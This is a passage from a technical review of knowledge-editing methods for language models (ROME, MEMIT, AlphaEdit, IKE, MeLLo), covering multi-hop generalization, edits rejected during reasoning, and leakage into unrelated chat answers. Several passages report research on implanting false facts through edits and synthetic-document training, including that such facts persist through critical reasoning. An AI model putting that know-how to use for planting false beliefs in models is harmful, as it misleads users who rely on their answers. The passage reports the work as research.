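Reasoning helped all of these editors, and on real changes it brought MEND fairly close to the unedited model. But most of the gap remained for ROME and MEMIT, so the format explains only part of their failure on that model.

Newer models may do better because they reason better, as Ye and colleagues argue. In their tests, scores for ROME and MEMIT rise with the general ability of the four models. But the smallest model, with half a billion weights, already scored 49.6 with ROME, three quarters of the best model's score. Either these questions need little reasoning or partial credit accounts for much of the difference. The questions are also relatively easy for ROME because they typically name the edited subject, which immediately produces the edited key.

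Gao and colleagues report less encouraging results on a capable model, Qwen3-32B. They found that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did poorly on multi-hop questions, particularly when the model reasoned step by step. They edited all the facts together, which may have done more damage than the single edits in the chat experiment.

Slocum and colleagues edited Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit and tested it on indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after an edit to the baking temperature. The edited model seldom used the new fact, while a model trained on synthetic documents usually did, except when the fact was absurd. This test was harder for AlphaEdit than editing one simple triple, because each fact was a whole story that they had to split into single-sentence edits.

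### When reasoning undoes an edit

Reasoning can also lead a model to reject the new fact. In one reply that the judge graded zero, an edited Qwen3.5 stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied this in models that reason about images. One edit was meant to make a model identify a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit appeared to succeed with teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it recognized the library and rejected the edit. They also tested IKE, a method that puts the edit and worked examples in the prompt. On rephrased image questions, a reasoning model called Vision-R1 gave the new answer and based it on the edit 57.2% of the time when the image was compatible with the edit, but only 10.8% when it wasn't. Rejecting the edit was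 arguably sensible, since an image is strong evidence. In a text chat, the model's other knowledge could similarly lead it to reject an edit.

Some edits damage the model's reasoning. Vision-R1 normally writes its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. After fine-tuning or WISE, none of its replies kept that format, and after GRACE only 0.5% did. Compositional generalization depends on the model still being able to reason after the edit. Ye and colleagues tested only single edits. Ren and colleagues also tested long sequences of edits and found that methods that change the weights consistently damaged core abilities. They think one reason is that a model's internal vectors hardly vary in some directions, so even a small change there can exceed the normal signal.

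A well-supported edit can persist through extended reasoning. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents for six false facts, then prompted it to think critically before answering. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently reduce its use of the false facts. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

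### Reasoning over stored edits

Reasoning can also help methods that keep edits outside the weights. A scope gate often misses a consequence of an edit because the consequence looks unlike the request. MeLLo, introduced in *MQuAKE*, splits a question into simpler ones, answers each, and checks each answer against the most similar stored edit. Splitting the question about the tower's country produces one about its city, which is a paraphrase of the request. On GPT-J, MeLLo beat MEMIT and MEND in every setting.

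Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, train a model once to reason about whatever stored edit the system retrieves. On CounterFact with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, this improved both generalization (the paraphrase score rose from 50.5% to 89.5%) and locality (the neighbourhood score rose from 47.2% to about 93%). On zsRE, though, the trained model scored higher than IKE on paraphrases (92.1% against 68.1%) but lower on locality (73.1% against 100%). The training changes the model's weights, which may account for some of the lost locality.

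### Leakage in chat

Ye and colleagues measured locality only by comparing the probabilities of two possible completions. That test showed frequent subject overfitting, but they didn't ask the same questions in chat, so it is unknown how often a user would see the error. A model that reasons might recall the right date for the Eiffel Tower before it answers. It might also write down a wrong fact and build on it, since the ability that lets it infer "Italy" from "Rome" would work just as well on a leaked answer. The Tamil epic poem suggests that models do sometimes build on a wrong fact, but it is a single case.

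Other papers have the same gap. Jeong and colleagues used freely written answers to test reliability and generalization after 3,000 edits, but they left out locality because their locality score compares individual token predictions.

Slocum and colleagues measured one kind of leakage in chat. Models trained only on synthetic documents often included the new fact in their answers to distantly related questions. One model, asked how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, cited the invented trial results from its training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a special marker greatly reduced such mentions, though they remained somewhat more common than before training. These changes had little effect on how deeply the models learned the fact. The test counts irrelevant mentions, so it doesn't show whether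 answers about neighbouring subjects or other attributes stayed correct.

Huang and colleagues use a measure that could help fill the gap. An AI judge reads both the reasoning and the final answer, and passes a reply only if an irrelevant edit has affected neither. Their own system, which retrieves edits instead of changing the weights for each new one, passed on 97.6% of text questions but only 68.1% of questions with images.
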